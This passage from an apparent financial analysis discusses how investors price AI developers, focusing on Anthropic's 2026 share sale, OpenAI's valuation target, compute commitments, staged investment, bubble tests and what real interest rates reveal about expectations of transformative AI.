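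A developer is most likely to need emergency funding when its growth has disappointed, which is also when investors will offer the worst terms. Its plan therefore shouldn't assume that it can always sell shares at the latest price.

### If transformative AI comes late

In October 2025 David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, wrote in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that "nothing short of AGI will be enough" to justify the investments proposed for the coming decade. People were then discussing data centres that would use 100 or even 250 gigawatts of power, while OpenAI's annualised revenue was a little over $12 billion and Anthropic's was more than $5 billion.

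Cahn also thought the boom might delay AGI, because companies were hiring researchers away from universities and putting nearly all their money into one approach. Two months later, in *AI in 2026*, Cahn (2025) predicted a year of delays in both building data centres and progressing towards AGI. AI has since improved faster than most forecasters expected, which counts against the prediction about AGI.

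Sales have also grown much faster than Cahn's argument seemed to allow. In July 2026, Cahn wrote in *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026) that AI coding had created a clearer way to earn money from data centres. But spending had risen too. Cahn doubled the roughly $750 billion that the largest cloud companies were expected to spend on data centres in 2026, to leave room for a 50% profit margin, and estimated that customers would eventually have to pay $1.5 trillion for the use of a single year's construction.

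If the equipment lasts five years, that is $300 billion a year, nearly three times the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in the third quarter. Each further year of construction adds to the total. Many other businesses use the same data centres, though, so these two companies don't have to earn it all.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans disputes the idea that only AGI could justify such spending. In *‘We could hit a wall’*, Milmo quotes him as saying that oil and gas extraction costs about $600 billion a year, and that AI could transform advertising, search and software without AGI. Milmo also quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks a halt in progress is unlikely but could cause a financial crash.

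Cahn's claim looks too strong now that businesses are paying so much for AI that falls short of AGI. But it was about investment planned for a whole decade, and current sales are still far too small to pay for the largest proposals. It also applies differently to Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, which can pay for much of their construction from existing profits, than to OpenAI and Anthropic, which need their AI sales to grow.

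Suppose progress stalls and Anthropic's revenue settles at $100 billion a year. If it could then cut its research spending and keep 25% of revenue as profit, it would earn $25 billion a year. At 20 times earnings, it would be worth $500 billion. Someone who bought shares at the $1.5 trillion valuation would lose two thirds of their money, but the company would still have a good business.

The commitments could prevent this. If Anthropic still owed $117 billion a year for compute, it would lose money on revenue of $100 billion however efficiently it ran everything else. It would have to resell the unwanted capacity or persuade its suppliers to accept less. If AI progress had stalled across the industry, other companies would probably have too much compute as well, so the capacity might sell for far less than Anthropic was paying.

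### Paying in stages

An investor or company can limit this danger by spending a small amount first and deciding about the rest later. Economists call the right, but not the obligation, to invest further a real option. It is valuable because the investor can stop after bad news and continue after good news.

Suppose an AI project costs $100 billion, has a 20% chance of success, and would be worth $400 billion if it succeeded. Paying for everything at the start has an expected value of 0.2 × $400 billion − $100 billion, or −$20 billion. Now suppose that a $10 billion trial would show whether the project will work, and that the company would spend the other $90 billion only after a good result. The expected value becomes

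−$10 billion + 0.2 × ($400 billion − $90 billion) = $52 billion.

The prize and the odds are the same, but the company no longer spends $90 billion on a project it knows will fail. The option is worth less if the trial is unreliable. If a quarter of the projects that would fail also produced a good trial result, the expected value would fall to $34 billion.

Fixed commitments reduce the expected value much more. If the company had already signed contracts requiring it to pay $60 billion of the remaining $90 billion whatever the result, the expected value would be only $4 billion, even with a perfectly reliable trial. If the project was going to fail, the company would still learn this from the trial, but too late to save most of the money.

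*Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (Kurz, Stricker and colleagues, 2026) builds a valuation method around such stages. It argues that a standard discounted cash flow forecast gives no value to a manager's right to delay, expand or abandon a project. The method keeps the standard forecast and adds a value for each milestone, such as a product launch or regulatory approval. Each milestone has its own probability, and its value includes the income it would bring and the chance to continue to the next stage, less the costs of regulation and of carrying out the work.

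Kurz and colleagues applied this method to one company selling AI-based energy software and found that most of the risk lay in the later stages. They present the case as a demonstration and haven't tested the method against companies' later sale prices. The probabilities come from experts' judgements, so the method can show exactly where two analysts disagree, but not which of them is right.

Milestones would still make an AI developer's plan much easier to judge. For example, a developer might agree to order more compute only after its current model had earned back its development cost, or after large customers had renewed their contracts at full price. Altman's "soft promise" to investors in 2019 included no such milestones.

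Real options can also justify some losses. Kurz and colleagues cite research on natural-resource companies, which keep loss-making sites open when the chance of better conditions later is worth more than closing. An AI laboratory that closed and lost its researchers would find it very hard to restart, so it may be reasonable to accept a period of losses in order to keep competing.

Some large investors already pay in stages. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, with $5 billion at once and up to $20 billion tied to milestones, according to inter.capital. Amazon can hold back most of this money if Anthropic misses the milestones. In return for the investment, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years.

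The choice of milestone also matters. capefearadvisors cites an Amazon quarterly report describing a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. Delivery shows that the chips have arrived, but not that customers will pay to use them. An investor who promised more money once a developer either listed its shares or built AGI would also be using a weak test, because the developer could collect the money just by listing. A listing would show that other investors wanted the shares, but not that AGI was close or that the business could make a profit.

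Anthropic has kept more freedom in at least one large contract. It agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029, for a total of up to $45 billion, but inter.capital reports that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. If demand fell short, Anthropic could leave for about $3.75 billion. SpaceX could also withdraw the capacity when Anthropic needed it most, and it has a reason to because it owns xAI, a rival developer.

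## How investors and analysts price these companies

Amazon is paying for part of its stake in Anthropic in stages, but stock market investors must pay for their shares in full upfront. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 is therefore a useful test of what investors will pay for an AI developer, and of how much of that price depends on transformative AI.

### A price based on 2028 revenue

Investors usually compare an established company's price with its profit. Anthropic had made very little profit, so its bankers compared its price with its revenue instead. Price divided by revenue is called a revenue multiple. For example, a company worth $100 billion with revenue of $10 billion has a multiple of 10.

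The bankers also looked further ahead than usual. Wang reported in *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (Reuters, August 2026) that Anthropic was forecasting revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. At the share sale's $1.5 trillion valuation, buyers paid about 7.7 times the middle of that forecast. At $2 trillion, the valuation many people expected over the summer, they would have paid about 10.3 times.

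Bankers often subtract a company's cash from its price before comparing the price with revenue, because a buyer of the whole company would get the cash too. Anthropic had $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments in June, and the share sale and private placement added about $119.5 billion. Excluding that money, the business was priced at roughly $1.25 trillion, or 6.4 times 2028 revenue. Much of the cash will go on compute, though, so shareholders can't count on getting it back.

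Anthropic could meet the revenue forecast even if its growth slowed sharply. Its sales were running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, after growing 47% that quarter. To reach $195 billion in 2028, they have to grow by about 15% a quarter. Its AI also doesn't have to do most human work, since $195 billion is less than 1% of the $30 trillion market that Anthropic planned to describe to investors.

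The price also depends on what happens after 2028. If Anthropic meets its forecast and keeps 25% of revenue as profit, it would earn about $49 billion. At 20 times profit, it would be worth $975 billion at the end of 2028, or about $806 billion today at a 10% discount rate. The other $700 billion or so of the $1.5 trillion would have to come from further growth. Some buyers may expect that growth to come from transformative AI, and others from businesses buying more of the same sort of software.

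### Comparing Anthropic with other expensive companies

Bankers also look at what investors pay for similar companies. Wang names three they considered when valuing Anthropic. Palantir, which sells data analysis software, was trading at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, and SpaceX were both at 41.6 times.

Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If it takes in between $17 billion and $25 billion in the fourth quarter, the share sale valued it at 26 to 30 times its 2026 revenue, well below the multiples for the three other companies in August. At 41.6 times revenue of $55 billion, Anthropic would have been worth about $2.3 trillion, so the talk of a $2 trillion valuation was in line with these comparisons.

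A comparison like this can show that Anthropic is cheaper than Palantir, but both could be too expensive. The three companies' prices include a lot of optimism about AI, and SpaceX itself owns an AI developer. If investors overestimate what AI will earn, that will raise the prices of all four companies, so each will look reasonably priced next to the others.

David Merkel of the investment firm Aleph Investments told Reuters that Anthropic could get a $2 trillion valuation, but wondered whether the valuation would last and whether AI adds enough to productivity. In early September, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket gave about a 60% chance that Anthropic would be worth at least $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

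Expectations then fell. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter but grew by less than half in the third. By late October, some investors were discussing valuations of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion, according to *AI*, a newsletter by a former Goldman Sachs employee (Parekh, 2026). The company first offered its shares at $70 to $78, which implied a valuation of about $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion. Oreskovic reported that strong demand let it charge $83 and sell 980 million shares instead of 825 million.

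The slower growth probably explains part of the drop from $2 trillion, which would mean that investors were paying close attention to ordinary sales. But technology shares also fell that autumn, and the figure first discussed may have been too high.

### PitchBook's scenarios

In *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) estimated in June what Anthropic would be worth under different assumptions. Investors had just valued the company at $965 billion. Rolfes used a discount rate of 12% and assumed growth of 3% a year after 2030.

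| Scenario | Revenue in 2030 | Share of revenue left as free cash flow | Estimated value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | $150 billion to $200 billion | 15% to 20% | $180 billion to $290 billion |
| Middle | $250 billion to $350 billion | 30% to 35% | $550 billion to $875 billion |
| Needed for the June price | $345 billion to $450 billion | 30% to 35% | $965 billion |
| Optimistic | $400 billion to $500 billion | 40% to 45% | $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion |

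The price in the share sale was near the top of the optimistic range, and the shares have since traded above it. Scaling up Rolfes's figures for the June price implies that a value of $1.5 trillion would require roughly $530 billion to $700 billion of revenue in 2030. If Anthropic took in $195 billion in 2028, its revenue would have to roughly triple in two years.

That requirement is probably too strict. A company whose revenue had just tripled would be unlikely to slow to 3% growth immediately, and a few more years of fast growth would make it worth much more. Peterson's method, which allows for ten years of growth, requires less revenue by 2030 but far more by 2036.

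Anthropic also spent less on compute than Rolfes expected, at 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter rather than 56. But Rolfes called the third quarter the real test, because a discount on compute from SpaceX was due to end in July. Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, so it is still unclear whether its costs will stay low.

The firms that publish these estimates have their own interests. PitchBook sells data to investors in private companies, and SemiAnalysis, which thought Anthropic might reach $6 trillion, sells research on the AI industry. Both benefit if investors stay interested in the industry, though clients would also pay for a well-founded warning. The banks have a more direct interest. Parekh reports that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led the sale with twenty other banks, and Rolfes notes that both also lead OpenAI's planned listing.

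### What Anthropic told buyers

Anthropic mentions transformative AI directly in its filing. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company says it wants to help people come safely through a period when this technology has "tremendous and potentially decisive influence" on much of what they do. The passage describes a mission but gives no date, probability or profit estimate, so an investor can't use it to value the shares.

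According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to improve itself. Someone who buys the shares only for the software business is therefore also betting on Anthropic's research into self-improving AI.

About 94 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus describe risks. The company warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that it may become harder to measure whether its models behave as intended, as Nolan reports. Companies can face lawsuits over risks they leave out, so they tend to list everything they can think of. The warnings show what Anthropic considers possible, but readers can infer little from them about how likely it is. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down the danger to sound like a normal business.

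Anthropic is more cautious about revenue and expects growth to slow, possibly by a lot, as it gets bigger and the market matures. According to Mowshowitz, it also plans to pay no dividends, so for now shareholders can make money only by selling their shares.

Buyers of Anthropic's shares also accept that profit isn't the company's only goal. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock, worth about $75 billion at the share-sale valuation, to a public benefit fund. Its directors can also weigh the public interest when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022 even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Anthropic's directors could turn down a similar offer, and shareholders would miss out on the gain.

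Gadinis also doubts that the trust set up to protect the mission could overrule the founders. The trust chooses three of the seven directors. Other shareholders choose three more, and the founders have 50.1% of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders are expected to control must approve the nominee. So pursuing the mission could reduce profits, but the founders will have a large say in how often that happens.

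### The first two weeks of trading

The share price has changed a great deal since the sale. The company's value in the table is based on the fuller share count used for the $1.5 trillion figure.

| Date (2026) | Share price | Value of the company | Multiple of 2028 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, share sale | $83.00 | $1.50 trillion | 7.7 |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $2.02 trillion | 10.3 |
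| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.76 trillion | 9.0 |
| Following week, low | $73.85 | $1.33 trillion | 6.8 |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $1.92 trillion | 9.9 |
| 3 December, high | $123.18 | $2.23 trillion | 11.4 |

Google Finance gives the opening price. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives the low and the 30 November close, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives the December high.

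Between the low and the high, Anthropic's value rose by two thirds, or about $890 billion, although it published no new accounts. Pejic attributes much of the rise to the index company MSCI adding Anthropic to an index of large companies, and to news that Anthropic's models might have broken some encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German market report, adds that the shares will soon join the Nasdaq 100 index, which could push them up further.

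The encryption news is evidence about what AI can do, so it could reasonably make investors more confident in the transformative-AI thesis. But joining an index raises the share price of a company in any industry, because funds that copy the index have to buy the company's shares, whatever their managers think of AI.

Other news about AI's abilities seems to have had less effect. Anthropic released its proof of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, the same week the shares fell to their low. Technology shares were falling generally, which may have hidden any benefit. It is also hard to say how much a mathematical proof should add to a company's future profits.

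A small change in expected long-run growth could explain a move this large. Under the growth formula that Durand criticised, with a discount rate of 10%, a company whose cash flow grows by 6% a year is worth 25 times next year's cash flow. If investors expect 7.6% growth instead, it is worth about 42 times, which is also a rise of two thirds. Nobody can forecast Anthropic's long-run growth to within 1.6 percentage points, so both prices were defensible.

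### OpenAI's lower target

OpenAI filed a confidential draft prospectus on 8 June, a week after Anthropic. It has not listed, and investors now expect it to do so in 2027, according to Parekh. It has been seeking private money, and in October it reportedly cut its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

Pejic thinks OpenAI is stuck in a "down-round trap", meaning it would have to sell shares for less than its last target. Investors can now instead buy Anthropic, which has higher revenue and a far smaller loss. Pejic argues that they would choose OpenAI only at a heavy discount, and that accepting one would leave OpenAI with less cash and make its story about the future less convincing.

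The two companies are a useful comparison because both could profit from transformative AI. If buyers cared only about that possibility, and thought the companies had similar chances, they would pay similar prices regardless of the companies' accounts. The table compares each company's price with its sales.

| | Valuation | Annual sales pace at the time | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 round | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
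| Anthropic, May 2026 round | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 share sale | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 round | $852 billion | $25 billion to $33 billion (June estimate) | 26 to 34 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 target | $1.25 trillion | $40 billion | 31 |

Anthropic's valuation has followed its sales quite closely. Between February and November, its sales pace rose almost fivefold and its valuation rose almost fourfold. This suggests investors pay a lot of attention to current business. It doesn't rule out that they also believe in transformative AI, because fast sales growth is also a reason to think AI will eventually do much more work.

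OpenAI's multiples are harder to explain from its accounts. It loses more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue, yet investors paid more per dollar of sales for OpenAI in March than for Anthropic in May. Rolfes rated Anthropic's business 8.2 out of 10 and OpenAI's 4.8, and concluded that the market had mispriced one of them.

If OpenAI were valued at the same multiple of revenue as Anthropic in its share sale, it would be worth about $880 billion, close to its March valuation and far below its target. Anthropic's shares have since risen, and at their price on the morning of 4 December, OpenAI would be worth about $1.2 trillion. OpenAI's target therefore now looks reasonable to investors who consider only revenue, but much too high if they also consider losses.

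There are several other explanations for the gap between the two companies.

- **A target is a request.** OpenAI chose the $1.25 trillion figure itself, and investors haven't yet paid it. Anthropic's price comes from actual sales of shares.
- **They have different customers.** ChatGPT has a huge audience of consumers, most of whom pay nothing. An investor might value them for future advertising, which doesn't show up in present revenue.
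- **They count sales differently.** Anthropic includes the cloud companies' share of some sales and OpenAI doesn't, which makes Anthropic's multiple look lower.
- **Conditions changed.** Pejic says that interest rates have risen and political opposition to AI has grown since June, so any company trying to raise money now would find it harder.

Pejic also cites a figure that Anthropic receives 55% of business spending on direct access to AI models, nearly double OpenAI's share. The figure may well be right, but it comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and so gains if people believe it.

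Losses also matter to an investor who cares only about transformative AI, because they make it more likely that OpenAI will run out of money, or sell much of itself to new investors, before the payoff arrives. Both a believer and a sceptic would therefore expect the company with heavier losses to have a lower price.

### Buying without believing in the thesis

Investors can have good reasons to buy shares at a $1.5 trillion valuation without believing that transformative AI is coming, or even that the company is worth that much. The price alone therefore doesn't show that they expect transformative AI.

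Investors in private companies often hold preferred shares, which may give them their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything. Suppose a fund pays $10 billion for 1% of a company, for a headline valuation of $1 trillion, and the company is equally likely to end up worth $1.6 trillion or $200 billion. An ordinary 1% stake would end up worth $16 billion or $2 billion, an average of $9 billion, so a buyer at $10 billion would lose money on average. If the fund's preferred shares let it take back its $10 billion in the bad case, it would get $16 billion or $10 billion, an average of $13 billion. The fund can therefore expect a profit even though the $1 trillion valuation is higher than the company's average value of $900 billion.

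This matters for OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, which came from a private round, but much less for Anthropic's listed shares, which have no such protection.

Suppliers have another reason to invest, because the developer may spend the money on their products. Seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting Anthropic stock at the share-sale price, Oreskovic reports. Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for a developer's shares that it thinks are worth $8 billion. If the developer spends the $10 billion on extra chips and half of that is profit, the chipmaker earns $5 billion on the order, for a net gain of $3 billion. Rolfes points out that Amazon and Google are both Anthropic's largest investors and its largest sources of revenue, so Anthropic could lose sales and funding together if either lost interest.

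Venture fund managers invest other people's money, typically charging about 2% of the fund's size each year plus 20% of any profit. On a $10 billion fund, the annual fee adds up to $2 billion over ten years even if every investment fails. Because the manager shares in the gains but not in the losses, a small chance of an enormous payoff is more attractive to the manager than to the fund's investors. But managers eventually have to raise another fund, so they can't ignore losses altogether.

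Many buyers also plan to sell before anyone knows whether AI will transform the economy. Someone who bought at $83 and sold at $106 made 28% in less than two weeks, and only had to predict what other investors would pay. Because Anthropic pays no dividends, even a patient shareholder will depend on later buyers for a return for some time.

The price also reflects the opinions of a fairly small group. Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public, about 5% of the total on the fuller count, and people apply the price set by the buyers of those shares to the other 95%. The economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that when investors disagree widely and it is difficult to bet against a share, the most optimistic ones end up owning it and setting its price. If so, $1.5 trillion may be closer to what enthusiasts think Anthropic is worth than to what the average investor thinks. When employees and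 early investors are allowed to sell more of their shares, the price will have to be one that a larger group of investors is willing to pay.

The price can also understate belief in transformative AI. An investor might be sure that AI will do most human work and still refuse to pay $83 a share, because competitors or governments might take the profits. Others might buy the shares as insurance against losing their jobs, even if they think the price is too high.

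### Tests for a bubble

Another approach is to look at the whole stock market for signs that prices have lost touch with the businesses behind them. Economists have developed statistical tests for this. In *Testing for Multiple Bubbles* (2015), Phillips, Shi and Yu describe a widely used one, which looks for prices that rise faster the higher they get. In its simplest form, it fits this equation to monthly data:

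change in y this month = a + b × (last month's y) + random error

Here y is a measure such as the ratio of share prices to dividends. In an ordinary market, b is zero or slightly negative, so a high ratio is no reason to expect a further rise. If b is clearly above zero, the ratio tends to rise faster as it gets higher. With a at zero and b at 0.04, a ratio of 50 would tend to rise by 2 in the next month, and a ratio of 100 would tend to rise by 4. The test estimates b over many periods and checks whether the strongest result is larger than chance would produce.

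Phillips, Shi and Yu applied the test to American share prices from 1871 to 2010. It identified several famous booms, including the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and those before the crashes of 1929 and 1987.

A test can detect a boom without showing that prices are too high. In an earlier paper, *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq* (2011), Phillips, Wu and Yu used a similar test and dated the start of the dot-com boom to mid-1995, when the Nasdaq index was at about 930. The index peaked above 5,000 in March 2000 and fell to a low of about 1,110 in October 2002. Someone who sold in mid-1995 would have avoided the crash, but the index never fell back to the level at which they sold.

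The test's result also depends on what prices are compared with. Phillips, Wu and Yu found that Nasdaq prices grew explosively in the 1990s but dividends didn't, which suggested that prices no longer reflected the underlying businesses. But Anthropic's quarterly revenue has grown explosively too, from $376 million in early 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh. A test on its valuation alone would probably find a bubble, but its ratio of valuation to sales has hardly changed since May.

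This kind of test would miss a multiple that is steady but wrong. If investors have paid 22 times sales all along and the right figure is 10, there is no acceleration to find. Applying several tests to the same prices doesn't help, because none of them contains information about what AI companies will earn in 2036. The tests also need years of data, and Anthropic's shares have traded for just over two weeks.

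In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), Greenwood, Shleifer and You found 40 cases since the 1920s in which an American industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of those cases, the shares fell by 40% or more within the next two years.

In the 40 cases studied, an industry whose share prices had risen very sharply had roughly even odds of a crash. Average returns afterwards were not unusually low, because some of the industries kept rising. Crashes were more likely when companies had been issuing a lot of new shares. AI developers have been issuing shares on a record scale, which is a reason for concern. But 40 cases is a small sample, and few involved a technology with comparable revenue growth.

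### What interest rates can show

Share prices combine beliefs about AI with beliefs about particular companies. Interest rates avoid this problem because a government bond pays the same amount whichever AI company succeeds. *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, therefore examines real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation.

People who expect to be much richer in 30 years have less reason to save now. People who expect to be dead have even less. In either case they lend less and borrow more, and real interest rates rise. Economists often write the relationship roughly as

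r = ρ + θg + d

where r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, g is the expected growth of their consumption, θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and d is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If people became certain that growth would be 20% a year, it would be 21%.

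Chow, Halperin and Mazlish support the theory with data from many countries showing that long-term real rates are higher when people expect faster growth. They first set out the argument in early 2023, when long-term real rates were low, and concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI in the next few decades. They prefer interest rates to share prices for this purpose because faster growth has opposite effects on shares, raising both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them.

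Their method is good at detecting whether investors are confident that transformative AI is coming, but much worse at detecting whether they see a modest chance of it. Take a 30-year bond with a real rate of 2%. Suppose there is some chance that AI will make people ten times richer by the time the bond matures, and that a dollar is worth a tenth as much to someone with ten times the money. The middle column of the table shows what the rate should then be. The last column assumes instead that AI leaves the typical household 25% poorer, as in Chen's model of AI shares as insurance.

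| Chance of transformative AI within 30 years | Real rate if everyone becomes ten times richer | Real rate if the typical household becomes 25% poorer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 100% | 10.1% | 1.0% |

A one-in-ten chance of widely shared, explosive growth would raise interest rates by only 0.3 percentage points, which is easy to miss among the effects of government borrowing and central bank policy. Yet a one-in-ten chance can be enough to support the transformative-AI thesis. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't consider such growth close to certain, but they can't show that AI shares are overpriced.

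The last column is a bigger problem for the method because if people expect AI to take their income, they have a reason to save more, which lowers rates. A low rate could then mean either that investors doubt transformative AI or that they fear it. But wealthy people and institutions own most bonds, and they may expect to gain from AI even if most workers lose.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measured US bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-linked government bonds and corporate bonds fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks.

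If Chow, Halperin and Mazlish are right, news that transformative AI was closer should have raised yields. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors either lowered their forecasts of consumption growth or came to think extreme outcomes, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, were less likely. A new model could have either effect if investors had expected a better one.

There were only a few releases in those two years, and other economic news in the following weeks moved bonds too. The models were far weaker than those of late 2026, so investors may react differently now. Rates have risen this year, as Pejic notes, which fits a growing belief in transformative AI. But companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centres, and that would push rates up even if every lender expected AI to remain useful software.
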